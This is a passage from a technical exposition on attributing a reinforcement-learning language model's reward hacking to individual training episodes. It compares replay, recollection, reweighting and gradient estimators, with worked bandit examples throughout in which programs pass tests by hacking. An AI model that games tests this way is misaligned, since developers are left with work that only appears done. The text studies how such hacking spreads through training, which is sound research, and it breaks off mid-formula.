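This matters when the recorded data contain many hacks. A learner that skipped the first hack will still learn hacking from the later ones, so the two learners may end up with similar policies and the direct effect may be small. Some of those later hacks may exist only because the first one changed the policy. Replay still includes them, and their contribution appears in the indirect effect.

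An episode's influence can persist through the optimizer's state as well as the learner's parameters. Liu and colleagues derive their estimator for plain gradient descent, but note that reinforcement learning for language models often uses adaptive optimizers such as Adam. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares. With the common decay rate of 0.9 for the gradient average, an episode's gradient still has about 35 percent of its initial weight in that average ten steps later. The average of squares scales the step for each parameter, so setting one episode's weight to zero can also change how far the learner moves in response to other episodes in the batch. Both copies of the learner must therefore start from the saved optimizer state as well as the saved parameters.

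In PPO, the episode also trains the value function, so the experimenter has to decide whether the trainee uses the sampler's recorded advantages or computes its own. The sampler's value function influences the trainee through the mediator if the recorded advantages are used, while the trainee's value function is part of the direct path if it computes its own. Both choices are defensible, but they measure slightly different effects. GRPO has no value function, so it doesn't require this choice.

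### The parameters as a recanting witness

A training episode's weight affects the final model only through the learner's state just after the update, whereas the treatment in the drug examples could affect the outcome without passing through any other recorded variable. The learner's state then determines both how the learner responds to later data and which data it generates. For plain gradient descent without a value function, this state is the parameters $\theta_{k+1}$.

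The direct effect is therefore path-specific, and $\theta_{k+1}$ is a recanting witness. Replay has to treat these parameters as if the episode had been removed along one path and kept along the other:

$$Y(0, M(1)) = Y\big(\theta_{k+1}(0),\; M(\theta_{k+1}(1))\big).$$

Avin and colleagues give a medical example with the same structure. The AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which affects survival directly and also leads doctors to prescribe antibiotics. Pneumonia corresponds to the parameters and antibiotics to the later rollouts.

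Copying the learner removes the usual obstacle to measuring such an effect. The experimenter can compute both $\theta_{k+1}(0)$ and $\theta_{k+1}(1)$ from one checkpoint, so their joint distribution is known. The same conflict arises in every later round, because each new set of parameters again affects both sampling and learning. Keeping two versions throughout, the sampler and the trainee, resolves it and mainly requires more compute.

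Counting the parameters as part of the mediator would also avoid the conflict, but the episode's direct effect would then always be zero, because everything the episode does passes through the learner's state. The mediator has to be the rollouts alone to separate learning from sampling.

### Ways to remove an episode

So far, removing an episode has meant giving its gradient zero weight. With a fixed dataset, this is usually the same as deleting the example. *MAGIC* (2025), a method for attributing a model's behaviour to its training data, defines weight zero to mean that the example is not in the training set. Under GRPO, zeroing an episode's gradient differs from deleting the episode because every member's advantage depends on the whole group's rewards.

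Suppose two of eight attempts at the merging task are hacks that pass, and the other six fail. The table shows the advantage that multiplies each attempt's gradient for different changes to the first hack. When the first hack is given zero weight, its entry of 0 is the effective multiplier.

| Change to the first hack | First hack | Second hack | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
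| Zero weight | 0 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| Deletion from the group | – | 2.45 | −0.41 |
| Reward of 0 instead of 1 | −0.38 | 2.65 | −0.38 |

Deleting the first hack increases the second's advantage by 41 percent. If the two programs are nearly identical, this increase makes up for some of the lost reinforcement. A developer might then conclude that the deleted program mattered little, because the increase hid part of its contribution. Deletion can also shorten the batch, which gives each remaining token a slightly larger share of the update if the code averages over tokens.

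When the hack has zero weight, its reward still counts in the group average. The treatment therefore isolates the effect of the program's own gradient on the learner, and excludes the effect of its reward on the average used to judge other attempts. That seems the better choice for measuring how reinforcing this program contributed to hacking.

Changing the reward simulates the case where the tests caught the hack. The episode then makes the learner less likely to write the program again, whereas an episode with zero weight contributes nothing to the update. Changing the reward is the more relevant treatment for someone deciding whether to improve the tests, and its effect may be considerably larger.

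One could also ask what would have happened if the policy had never written the program. The answer depends on what the policy would presumably have written instead. If the replacement had failed, the second hack would have an advantage of 2.65, as in the last row, but the negative advantage would apply to different text. If the replacement had been another hack, almost nothing might change. One would therefore have to average over the attempts the policy might have made. Rege avoids this averaging by leaving the episode in the history and suppressing only its update. Removing an episode also differs from suppressing its update if the training code chooses later tasks according to past success, because an episode with zero weight would still count as a success.

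Liu and colleagues remove one sample from one minibatch, but PPO can use the same rollouts in several passes, so giving a whole episode zero weight means masking all of its tokens in every pass.

### A two-round example

Rege's two-armed bandit is small enough to compute all four combinations by hand. In each round the learner hacks with probability $p$ and otherwise attempts an honest solution. An attempt without reward changes nothing. After a reward, the update is

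$$\text{logit}(p_{\text{new}}) = \begin{cases} \text{logit}(p) + \eta/p & \text{after a hack,} \\ \text{logit}(p) - \eta/(1-p) & \text{after an honest solution,} \end{cases}$$

where $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The division by the action's probability gives rare actions more weight.

For the first round, take the numbers from one of Rege's proofs. The learner starts with $p = 0.25$ and $\eta = (\ln 3)/4$, and its first attempt is a rewarded hack. This adds $\ln 3$ to the logit and raises $p$ to 0.5. If the hack has zero weight, $p$ stays at 0.25. For the second round, assume that hacks always earn a reward, that honest attempts do so 95 percent of the time, and that $\eta = 0.1$. There are three possible rollouts:

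| Second-round rollout | Chance under $M(1)$ | Chance under $M(0)$ | Final $p$ if $X=1$ | Final $p$ if $X=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded hack | 0.500 | 0.2500 | 0.550 | 0.332 |
| Rewarded honest solution | 0.475 | 0.7125 | 0.450 | 0.226 |
| Unrewarded honest attempt | 0.025 | 0.0375 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

Each combination takes its chances from one learner and its final probabilities from one learner, which may be different. For replay this gives

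$$E[Y(0, M(1))] = 0.5 \times 0.332 + 0.475 \times 0.226 + 0.025 \times 0.250 \approx 0.2796.$$

The same calculation gives 0.5012 for $Y(1,M(1))$, 0.4770 for $Y(1,M(0))$ and 0.2533 for $Y(0,M(0))$. The first hack therefore raised the expected final hack rate by 24.8 percentage points, which one can divide in two ways:

$$24.8 = \underbrace{22.4}_{\text{pure direct}} + \underbrace{2.4}_{\text{total indirect}} = \underbrace{22.2}_{\text{total direct}} + \underbrace{2.6}_{\text{pure indirect}}.$$

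The mediated interaction is −0.2 points, negative because the second-round rollout affects the learner that skipped the first hack slightly more. A rewarded hack raises that learner's final probability by 10.6 points more than a rewarded honest solution would, compared with 10.0 points for the learner that kept the first hack. About a tenth of the effect is rollout-mediated under either decomposition, so the choice between them hardly matters here.

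The example also shows the two parts of the direct path. Immediately after the first update, the learners' hack probabilities differ by 25 points. Training both on the same second-round rollout narrows this gap by 2.8 points on average, leaving a total direct effect of 22.2 points. The difference in their rollouts then adds 2.6 points, for a total effect of 24.8. These two second-round changes nearly cancel, so the total alone could make the second round appear to have done almost nothing.

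The result depends strongly on the learning rate in the second round. If $\eta$ in that round is 0.5 instead of 0.1, the total effect falls to about 21 points. The first decomposition now assigns 10 points to the direct path and 11 to the rollout-mediated path, and the second assigns 7 and 14, so the rollout-mediated path is larger in both. A learner that skipped the first hack but trains on a rewarded second hack ends at 0.71, almost the same as the 0.73 of the learner that trained on both. Training on the recorded data thus erases most of the direct effect, while the choice between hacking and honesty in the second round matters much more than before. The first episode and its immediate effect are identical in the two versions, so one cannot tell which path is larger by inspecting that episode alone.

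The interaction shrinks quickly as the change in weight gets smaller. With the original learning rates, reducing the first hack's weight from 1 to 0.9 lowers the expected final hack rate by 2.7 points, and the interaction is less than a thousandth of a point. For changes this small, the two decompositions give nearly the same results. They can differ noticeably when an episode is removed altogether. With the larger second step, they differ by almost 3 points.

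### Single runs and averages

These effects are all averages over what the learner might do later, but a developer usually has one recorded run. In the bandit with the smaller second step, replaying that run would give a direct effect of 21.8 points if the second attempt was a rewarded hack, 22.4 if it was a rewarded honest solution, and 25 if it was an unrewarded honest attempt. The average of these values, weighted by their probabilities under $M(1)$, is the total direct effect of 22.2.

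Re-collecting rollouts is more sensitive to chance. Suppose the recorded second attempt was a hack, so the run ended at 0.550. Rerunning the second round with new random numbers, without changing the first episode, would give 0.501 on average. Comparing the recorded run with these reruns would show a spurious effect of 4.9 points, almost twice the true pure indirect effect. Rege's definition avoids this by averaging over possible futures both with and without the change.

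Mahale shows how serious this error can be in a four-step example of an agent's run. Resampling all later steps and comparing the result with the recorded run gives a step that cannot influence the outcome the same estimated effect as the decisive step. Mahale's remedy is to use the same random numbers in both runs. In the bandit, both learners would use the same random number between 0 and 1, and each would hack if it is below their own $p$. The learners with $p = 0.5$ and $p = 0.25$ would then make the same choice three quarters of the time. The method is harder to apply to language models, because once two answers differ in one token, the model chooses later tokens in different contexts.

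Even with shared random numbers, direct and indirect effects can oppose each other. In Mahale's example, the outcome depends half on a retrieval step and half on a later step that usually copies it. In about one run in ten, the later step does the opposite, so the two influences cancel and the total effect of the retrieval is zero, although its direct effect has a size of 0.25. The same could happen in training if an episode makes hacking more likely through its own gradient but leads to later rollouts that discourage it. If the direct effect were +10 points and the indirect effect −15, the total would be −5, and the indirect effect would be three times the size of the total. In such a case, the two effects are informative in points but not as percentages of the total.

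## What recorded rollouts can and cannot reveal

Developers usually keep the rollouts of a training run, but they rarely retrain to measure one episode's effect. Rege worked out when the stored data are enough to determine that effect. The theorems mostly concern *influence*, the rate at which the expected outcome changes as the episode's weight increases from 1. If an episode has an influence of 0.2 on the final hack rate, increasing its weight from 1 to 1.01 raises that rate by about 0.2 percentage points.

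As before, the history stays fixed up to and including the episode, while the later rollouts can vary.

### Two terms from the product rule

Let $P_w(m)$ be the probability that a learner which gave the episode weight $w$ goes on to generate the later rollouts $m$. As before, $Y(w, m)$ is the outcome for a learner that gave the episode weight $w$ and then trained on $m$. When the altered learner samples its own rollouts, the expected outcome is

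$$\Psi(w) = \sum_m P_w(m)\, Y(w, m).$$

The weight appears in both factors, so differentiating at $w = 1$ gives two terms:

$$\Psi'(1) = \underbrace{\sum_m P_1(m)\, \frac{\partial Y(w,m)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1}}_{\text{expected replay influence}} + \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{\partial P_w(m)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1} Y(1,m)}_{\text{future-law correction}}.$$

This is Rege's first theorem. The first term keeps the probabilities of the later rollouts fixed and changes how the learner responds to them. The second keeps the result of each sequence of rollouts fixed and changes how likely that sequence is. In mediation terms, which Rege does not use, the first is the direct effect of a small change in weight and the second is the rollout-mediated effect.

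This division is unique because the mediated interaction is second-order in the weight change and so disappears from the derivative. With a fixed dataset, $P_w$ does not depend on $w$, so the second term is zero and replay gives the whole influence.

The second term can be written more intuitively. The probabilities always sum to 1, so their derivatives sum to 0, and subtracting any constant from $Y(1,m)$ leaves the result unchanged. Rege subtracts the hack rate just after the episode's own update. The term then resembles a covariance between how much more likely a sequence of rollouts becomes and how much training on it changes the hack rate. It is zero if the weight does not affect the later rollouts, or if they all lead to the same final hack rate.

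### Identical records, opposite influence

Suppose a developer knew the probability of every possible sequence of later rollouts in the original process and, for each sequence, how the final model would respond to any change in the episode's weight. Rege's second theorem shows that even this information, which is far more than any stored run contains, would not determine the episode's total influence.

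The proof uses a learner with one parameter $\theta$ and two rounds. The first round always produces the same episode, and its update sets $\theta = w - 1$. The original learner has $w = 1$, so its $\theta$ is 0. The second round produces a 1 with probability $\sigma(\gamma\theta)$ and a 0 otherwise, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $\gamma$ is a fixed property of the environment. The final outcome is the result of the second round.

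In the original process, the outcomes 0 and 1 each have probability 1/2 for any value of $\gamma$. Every replay ends at the recorded result, so the replay influence is zero. But when the altered learner collects a new second result, the expected outcome is $\sigma(\gamma(w-1))$, which has slope $\gamma/4$ at $w = 1$. Removing the episode would lower the expected outcome from 0.50 to 0.12 if $\gamma = 2$ and raise it to 0.88 if $\gamma = -2$, even though the records and replays are the same in both cases.

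In mediation terms, complete replay information gives $Y(x,m)$ for every weight $x$ and every sequence of rollouts $m$, and it gives the distribution of $M(1)$ but not of $M(0)$. A doctor would be in the same position if they knew the recovery rate for every combination of drug and protein level but had measured the protein only in treated patients.

### Reweighting the original rollouts

Sometimes one can calculate the missing distribution. Rege considers environments in which each interaction consists of a context $x$ (the task), an action $a$ (the model's answer) and a reward $r$, with probability

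$$D(x \mid \text{history})\; \pi_\theta(a \mid x)\; P(r \mid x, a, \text{history}).$$

The learner's parameters appear only in the middle factor, so Rege calls this the *action-only* class. To see how likely an altered learner would have been to generate some recorded rollouts, one replays them with the new weight and compares the two learners' probabilities for each recorded answer:

$$\Lambda_w(m) = \prod_{s} \frac{\pi_{\vartheta_s}(a_s \mid x_s)}{\pi_{\theta_s}(a_s \mid x_s)}.$$

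Here $\vartheta_s$ are the parameters of the replayed learner and $\theta_s$ those of the original. The factors for tasks and rewards are the same for both learners and cancel. It follows that $P_w(m) = \Lambda_w(m)\,P_1(m)$, and therefore

$$\Psi(w) = E\big[\Lambda_w(M)\; Y(w, M)\big],$$

where the average is over rollouts from the original process. A replay thus supplies two numbers, the final hack rate and the weight $\Lambda_w$. The plain average of the hack rates gives the replay result, and the weighted average gives the result of recollection.

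In the two-round bandit above, removing the first hack lowers the chance of a second hack from 0.50 to 0.25. A recorded second hack therefore gets weight 0.25/0.50 = 0.5, and a recorded honest attempt gets 0.75/0.50 = 1.5, whether or not it earned a reward. The weighted average of the replayed hack probabilities is 0.253, which matches the earlier value of $Y(0,M(0))$ and requires no new sampling. Applying the same weights to the original learner's outcomes gives $Y(1,M(0))$, so the records are enough to divide the effect either way.

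This calculation requires a known update rule, known action probabilities, and an outcome one can evaluate for any resulting model, for instance by running the model on the held-out tasks. It also requires *overlap*, meaning that the original learner could have generated any rollout the altered learner could. If the original learner never hacks in the second round, reweighting its rollouts cannot show what a second hack would have done.

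*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) compares replay and reweighting for the system that places advertisements on the Bing search engine. Replay requires knowing every causal link between the change and the measured outcome, while reweighting requires only the probabilities that the change affects. However, reweighting works only if the relevant choice was randomized during data collection. The engineers randomly varied the thresholds that decide which advertisements appear prominently, and collected 22 million result pages over five weeks. Their estimates of the effect of lowering the thresholds by about 18 percent closely matched measurements from a separate sample of pages where they had made that change.

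The Bing estimates treated every page as an independent trial and ignored how users and advertisers might later react. In a training run, the corresponding reactions are the rollout-mediated effect and can't be ignored, so everything after the episode counts as one trial. A recorded run therefore gives only one draw of $\Lambda_w(M)\,Y(w,M)$, while the identity above applies to its average.

Reweighting fails if the learner's parameters affect tasks or rewards in an unknown way. Rege shows this by reusing the one-parameter example with the second result as a reward or a task. The recorded data are the same for every $\gamma$, but the influence is still $\gamma/4$.

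### Which language-model runs qualify

Training on programming problems can fit the action-only class well. If the tasks come from a fixed list in random order and the same unit tests grade every program, the model affects its later data only through the programs it writes.

The method also allows tasks and rewards to depend on the recorded history. For example, a curriculum can assign harder problems after a set number of recorded successes, since both learners have the same record in a replay. Developers can also retrain a reward model on recorded answers for the same reason. But if a curriculum tests each new checkpoint without storing the results, the parameters affect the next tasks in a way that is not recorded. A reward from a probe of the model's internal activations also depends directly on the parameters. Such a dependence rules out the method only if its form is unknown, because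 a developer who knows the form can include its probabilities in the ratio.

Language models satisfy overlap in principle because they give every token a positive probability, but many systems exclude unlikely tokens during sampling. Top-p sampling, for example, limits the choice to the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a set threshold. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) recommends top-p sampling for reinforcement learning because it keeps extremely improbable tokens from becoming training targets, and combines it with a method that retains the sampling masks, which record the excluded tokens. A sufficiently small change in an episode's weight usually leaves the set of allowed tokens the same, but removing the episode may let in a token that the original learner could never have sampled, in which case overlap fails. Retained masks make it possible to check for this, at least on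 the recorded text.

The action probabilities in the formula are also uncertain. Large training systems use one program to generate text quickly and another to compute gradients, and the two can give different probabilities for the same token under the same parameters. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that the difference was small on average in a run with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, but that the log-probabilities of some tokens differed by nearly 1, a factor of about 2.7 in probability. In the first ten steps of another run, 17.3 percent of the tokens became less likely despite a positive advantage or more likely despite a negative one. This did not happen when the two programs matched exactly. A single episode changes later probabilities only slightly, so these errors could easily be larger than its effect.

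Even with exact probabilities, the product of per-token probability ratios becomes unstable as the number of tokens grows. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) gives an example in which the variance of these importance weights grows exponentially with the length of the recorded trajectory. Dividing the weights by their sum, a common remedy, does not remove the exponential growth.

Suppose removing one episode changes the probability of each later token by a typical 0.1 percent, independently from token to token. With a million tokens per round, the variance of $\Lambda$ is about 1.7 after one round and about 22,000 after ten. After ten rounds, one would therefore need roughly 22,000 recorded continuations to learn as much as from one new run without the episode. Running the training again would take much less compute, so for long runs the identification result is mostly of theoretical interest.

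One can limit the largest weights, but this introduces some bias. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* discards samples whose weight exceeds a limit and uses the known range of the outcome to bound the resulting error. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, 2026) corrects policy updates for the mismatch between the training and inference programs, using a cap that is stricter for tokens in which the model is more confident. Neither method recovers information about rollouts that the original learner almost never produced.

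The problem is less severe for influence than for removal, because differentiating the product gives a sum with one term per token, whose variance grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens.

### When replay gets the sign wrong

Replay is often the only practical calculation, so it matters how misleading it can be. Rege proves that the expected replay influence can be negative while the total influence is positive. The proof uses a rewarded pull of arm 1, which corresponds to a rewarded hack here. The paper's informal explanation instead uses an attempt that earns no reward, but in Rege's bandit such an attempt leaves the policy unchanged, so its weight has no effect.

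The starting point and rewards are the same as in the earlier two-round example, where the first hack raises the hack probability from 1/4 to 1/2, but the second step size is now $\eta = 2$. Just after the first update, the derivative of the hack probability with respect to the episode's weight is $(\ln 3)/4 \approx 0.275$.

With such a large step, the second attempt almost settles the outcome. The final hack probability is 0.982 after a rewarded hack, 0.018 after a rewarded honest solution, and 0.5 after an honest attempt without reward. The direct influence depends on how these values change with the hack probability $p$ that the learner brings into the second round. At $p = 1/2$, the slope is

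$$\frac{1-\eta}{\cosh^2 \eta} \approx -0.071$$

after either kind of rewarded attempt, and 1 after an unrewarded one. The direct influence is therefore

$$0.275 \times \big[0.975 \times (-0.071) + 0.025 \times 1\big] \approx -0.012.$$

The rollout-mediated influence comes from replacing an honest second attempt with a hack:

$$0.275 \times \big[0.982 - (0.95 \times 0.018 + 0.05 \times 0.5)\big] \approx 0.258.$$

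The total is about +0.246. Repeating the calculation with a second step size of 0.1 gives a very different division:

| Second step size | Direct | Rollout-mediated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.245 | +0.027 | +0.272 |
| 2 | −0.012 | +0.258 | +0.246 |

The slope is negative because the update divides the step by the probability of the chosen action. When two learners train on the same rollout of a rewarded hack, the one slightly less inclined to hack gets a larger update, and with a step size of 2 it ends up more inclined to hack than the other. Training on the same rewarded honest solution also reverses their order, because the learner more inclined to hack gets the larger update towards honesty.

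A developer with one recorded run would almost certainly get the wrong impression of the first hack's effect. The second attempt earns a reward in 97.5 percent of runs, and replaying any of these gives an influence of about −0.019. Replaying any of the other 2.5 percent gives +0.275. Replay and re-collecting the rollouts also disagree when the first hack is removed completely. Under replay, the final hack probability is then 0.4 percentage points higher on average, so a developer who relied on replay would conclude that the first hack had slightly protected the model against hacking. When the rollouts are re-collected, the final hack probability is 23.7 percentage points lower.

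But the example requires extreme conditions. The second step size must exceed 1, and if it is 2, honest attempts must earn a reward at least 87 percent of the time. Few language-model updates move a policy from 50 to 98 percent because of one attempt. The example shows that replay can give the wrong sign, but not how often this happens in practice.

### Small steps over many rounds

Rege also gives conditions under which replay is accurate. Suppose that the hack probability always stays between $c$ and $1-c$, and that no step size exceeds $c/(1-c)$. In the bandit, an episode in round $k$ then satisfies

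$$\big|\text{total influence} - \text{expected replay influence}\big| \le \frac{L_F\,(T-k)}{16\,c^3}\; \eta_k \sum_{u=k+1}^{T} \eta_u,$$

where $L_F$ is the largest rate at which the outcome can change with the hack probability. If every step has size $\eta$ and the number of rounds is fixed, the difference is of order $\eta^2$. The replay influence is typically of order $\eta$, so for small enough steps it dominates.

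With a second step size of 0.1, the example above meets these conditions for $c = 1/4$. The bound is 0.11, while the actual difference is 0.027. A step size of 2 is far above the limit of 1/3.

The bound is much less useful for rare behaviour. If the policy hacks in 1 percent of its attempts, $c$ can be at most 0.01, and the factor $1/(16c^3)$ is at least 62,500. The theorem is therefore of little use for studying the first hacks in a run, which someone looking for the start of reward hacking would most want to examine.

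Smaller steps also usually mean more rounds. An exactly solvable variant of Rege's bandit shows why the number of rounds matters. In this variant, hacks and honest attempts both always earn a reward, each later step has size $\eta$, and the outcome is the logit of the final hack probability. If both learners train on the same recorded rollouts, each round multiplies the expected difference between their logits by $1-\eta$. If the altered learner samples its own rollouts, its greater tendency to hack exactly offsets this shrinkage on average, and the total influence stays constant. After $N$ further rounds, replay therefore captures a share $(1-\eta)^N$ of the total.

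With $\eta = 0.01$, this share is 90 percent after 10 rounds and 37 percent after 100. By then, most of the influence passes through later rollouts, even though each step is small and the policy would typically stay well away from 0 and 1. This is consistent with the bound, which grows with the square of the number of rounds when the step size is constant. A small learning rate alone is therefore no reason to ignore the rollout-mediated path. Liu and colleagues found the sampling effect to be small in the tasks they tested, but warn that this may not always hold.

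### Letting rollouts respond for a limited time

Rege's general analysis divides the future-law correction into contributions from individual rounds. Three factors limit the contribution of round $s$: how far apart the altered and original parameters still are, how strongly the distribution of rollouts responds to that difference, and how much the expected final outcome depends on which rollouts the round produces. If any of the three is zero, the round contributes nothing. In the sign-reversal example, the third factor is close to its maximum because the second attempt can move the final hack probability almost to 0 or 1.

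*Depth-$L$ truncation* is an approximation between replay and recollection. The altered learner generates the rollouts for the first $L$ rounds after the episode. After that, the rollouts come from a copy that gave the episode its original weight but trained on the same new rollouts. The altered learner keeps training on all of them until the end of the run. With $L = 0$ this is replay averaged over possible futures, and with $L = T-k$ it is full recollection. The error equals the sum of the contributions from the rounds after the cutoff.

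In the exactly solvable bandit with $\eta = 0.01$ and 100 later rounds, allowing the rollouts to respond for 10 rounds raises the share of the influence captured from 37 to 46 percent, and allowing 50 rounds raises it to 76 percent. The first few rounds contribute slightly more than the later ones, but no short window captures close to all of the influence.

Rege's error bound shows when a short window is enough. If later training on shared rollouts multiplies the difference between the two learners by at most $\rho < 1$ per round, and the other two factors in the bound stay within constant limits, the bound on the part omitted by a window of $L$ rounds shrinks like $\rho^L$. With $\rho = 0.9$ and a long run, a window of 22 rounds leaves out less than 10 percent of the bound on the correction. If the difference does not shrink, a window of 10 rounds in a run of 100 leaves out 90 percent of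 the bound.

Truncation also makes reweighting more practical. The sampling probabilities after the cutoff are those of the original process, so the ratio $\Lambda$ only needs to cover the first $L$ rounds. In the example with a million tokens per round, stopping after one round reduces the variance from 22,000 to 1.7. However, leaving out the later rounds introduces bias, which could be large if hacking spreads slowly at first and accelerates once hacks appear in most groups.

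## Estimating both effects from gradients

Retraining once for every episode takes too much compute, and reweighting stored rollouts becomes unreliable over many rounds. Gradient methods estimate every sample's influence from one recorded run, on the assumption that each influence is small. Some cover only the round in which a sample appears, while RL-IF tracks a sample's influence through both later training and later sampling.

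### Scores within one round

Hu and colleagues score each record that PPO trains on. A record is one action, together with its situation, reward and advantage. The score applies TracIn to a single round, adding up inner products over the gradient steps that used record $z$:

$$I(z) = \sum_{j:\, z \in \mathcal{B}_j} \nabla_\theta f(\theta_j) \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}^{\text{PPO}}(\theta_j, z).$$

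Here $\mathcal{B}_j$ is the minibatch (the part of the round's data used in one gradient step), $\mathcal{L}^{\text{PPO}}$ is the objective that PPO maximizes, and $f$ is the outcome of interest. A positive score means that training on the record raised $f$.

One choice of $f$ is the log-probability of a particular action in a particular situation. The other stands in for expected return, the total reward the policy earns on average:

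$$f^{\text{return}}(\theta) = E_{(s,a)\sim\pi^{\text{ref}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \hat A^{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big].$$

Return is an awkward target because it is noisy and because changing the policy also changes the data used to evaluate it. The surrogate instead takes its actions and advantages from a fixed reference policy, the one at the start of the round, so the round's rollouts can serve as evaluation data.

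In FrozenLake, a small grid-navigation task, the most harmful records tended to have inaccurate advantages. Many of these advantages had the wrong sign, so PPO reinforced poor moves or discouraged good ones. In a driving simulator, Hu and colleagues traced how a policy learned to slow down behind another car. Early in training, the most influential records paired slowing down with a positive advantage, whatever the traffic. Later, they came from traffic situations similar to this one.

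Filtering out records with negative scores before each update let training match standard PPO in 20 to 67 percent fewer rounds across six tasks. Removing records at random made training worse. On a 2.7-billion-parameter language model trained to write less toxic text, filtering discarded about half the data and cut the total running time to about a quarter.

The method stops at the end of the round because sampling is random and, as Hu and colleagues put it, non-differentiable. They warn that the error from ignoring sampling may grow exponentially over rounds. They also acknowledge that their score has no clear counterfactual interpretation.

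Later methods for language models also compare gradients at a single point in training. *Dynamic Important Example Mining for Reinforcement Finetuning* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to samples whose gradients agree with the whole batch's. If most rewarded programs in a batch are hacks, this method could therefore give more weight to another hack. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) scores whole episodes against the average gradient on a validation set and discards those with negative scores.

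In *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) sample answers once from the initial model, then use probability ratios to estimate the current policy's gradient for each prompt from these older, "off-policy" answers. This saves time because generating a batch of answers with a 1.5-billion-parameter model took about 320 seconds, while computing the batch's gradients took 36. Training on the best-scoring 10 percent of prompts at each stage gave a 2.66-fold speed-up, measured in training steps. The score ranks prompts rather than episodes and does not estimate how training on one answer changes later ones.

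### Later rounds with fixed rollouts

Scores from a single round can be poor estimates of a sample's effect at the end of training. Liu and colleagues found that these scores tend to overestimate the long-term value of samples from late in an episode. A 2026 workshop paper, *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning*, therefore uses rollouts from a later, better policy to define the outcome. It estimates the effect of removing a sample and retraining on the recorded rollouts, which it calls replay leave-one-out. The estimates correlated strongly with the results of actually retraining on those recorded rollouts. This is evidence that gradients can estimate the direct effect, but Rege proved that replay alone cannot determine the total effect.

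With fixed rollouts, the calculation is the same as in supervised learning. Suppose two learners' parameters differ by a small vector $\Delta$, and both take a gradient step on the same batch. Their difference becomes

$$(I - \eta H)\,\Delta,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H$ is the Hessian of the average loss on the batch. The difference shrinks in directions where the loss curves upward and grows where it curves downward. Multiplying these matrices over all later steps carries an episode's first effect to the end of the run.

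Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, tested such products in supervised training. The usual formula assumes plain gradient descent, but most language models are trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. For GPT-2 at a learning rate of 0.0001, the formula's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.73 for a version that tracks AdamW's internal state. Errors also grew with the learning rate and the number of remaining steps. On a small image classifier, even the corrected version's correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.09 when the learning rate rose from 0.00001 to 0.001. An estimate of the direct effect can therefore be poor even without resampling.

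### Adding the effect on later rollouts

RL-IF, the estimator that Liu and colleagues derive, adds the missing response of the rollouts. Take the case of one gradient step per round, and let $\ell$ be the loss, which training minimizes. As before, let $\vartheta$ be the parameters of the learner that trains and $\varphi$ those of the learner that generates the rollouts. The average update in round $t$ is

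$$F_t(\vartheta, \varphi) = \vartheta - \eta_t\, E_{x \sim P_t(\cdot \mid \varphi)}\big[\nabla_\theta \ell(\vartheta, x)\big].$$

In ordinary training, $\vartheta$ and $\varphi$ are the same parameters $\theta_t$. Let $\Delta_t$ be the derivative of $\theta_t$ with respect to the episode's weight. The chain rule gives one term for each role:

$$\Delta_{t+1} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial \vartheta}}_{A_t} \Delta_t + \underbrace{\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial \varphi}}_{B_t} \Delta_t .$$

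The matrix $A_t$ is the factor $I - \eta_t H_t$ from training on fixed rollouts. The matrix $B_t$ describes how a change in the sampler changes the average update. One cannot differentiate a single random rollout, but one can differentiate an average over rollouts, because the probabilities vary smoothly with the parameters. For any function $g$,

$$\nabla_\varphi E_{x \sim P(\cdot \mid \varphi)}[g(x)] = \sum_x g(x)\, \nabla_\varphi P(x \mid \varphi)^\top = E\big[g(x)\, \nabla_\varphi \log P(x \mid \varphi)^\top\big],$$

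since $\nabla P = P\, \nabla \log P$. The gradient $\nabla \log P$ is called the *score function*, and the policy gradient rests on the same identity. Setting $g = \nabla_\theta \ell$ and averaging over the $b$ recorded samples gives

$$B_t = -\frac{\eta_t}{b} \sum_{x \in D_t} \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_t, x)\; \nabla_\theta \log P_t(x \mid \theta_t)^\top .$$

When $B_t$ multiplies $\Delta_t$, the inner product $\nabla \log P_t(x \mid \theta_t) \cdot \Delta_t$ is the relative change in the probability of rollout $x$, and the remaining factor is the parameter step from training on $x$. So if an early hack makes a later hack 10 percent more likely, the formula adds a tenth of the step from training on the recorded later hack.

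Over two later rounds, the product of the matrices expands to

$$(A_2 + B_2)(A_1 + B_1) = A_2A_1 + A_2B_1 + B_2A_1 + B_2B_1 .$$

In a replay, the sampler's parameters stay at their recorded values, so the derivative with respect to $\varphi$ contributes nothing and only $A_2A_1$ remains. In mediation terms, which Liu and colleagues do not use, this product gives the direct effect of a small change in weight. Every product containing a $B$ is rollout-mediated:

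- In $A_2B_1$, the episode changes the next round's rollouts, and the resulting difference persists through training on a shared batch.
- In $B_2A_1$, the difference from the episode's own gradient survives one round of training and then changes the following rollouts.
- In $B_2B_1$, changed rollouts change the policy, which changes the rollouts again.

Over $H$ later rounds, the expansion has $2^H$ terms, and all but one are rollout-mediated.

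PPO takes $M$ gradient steps on each round's rollouts. The parameters at the start of the round generated all of them, so $B$ always acts on the difference at that point. If $\Delta^{(j)}$ is the difference after step $j$ of the round, then

$$\Delta^{(j)} = A^{(j)} \Delta^{(j-1)} + B^{(j)} \Delta^{(0)} .$$

Combining the steps gives one matrix for each round $t$,

$$C_t = A_t^{(M)} \cdots A_t^{(1)} + \sum_{q=1}^{M} A_t^{(M)} \cdots A_t^{(q+1)}\, B_t^{(q)} .$$

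For a sample $z$ used in step $l$ of round $k$, the influence on the final outcome is then

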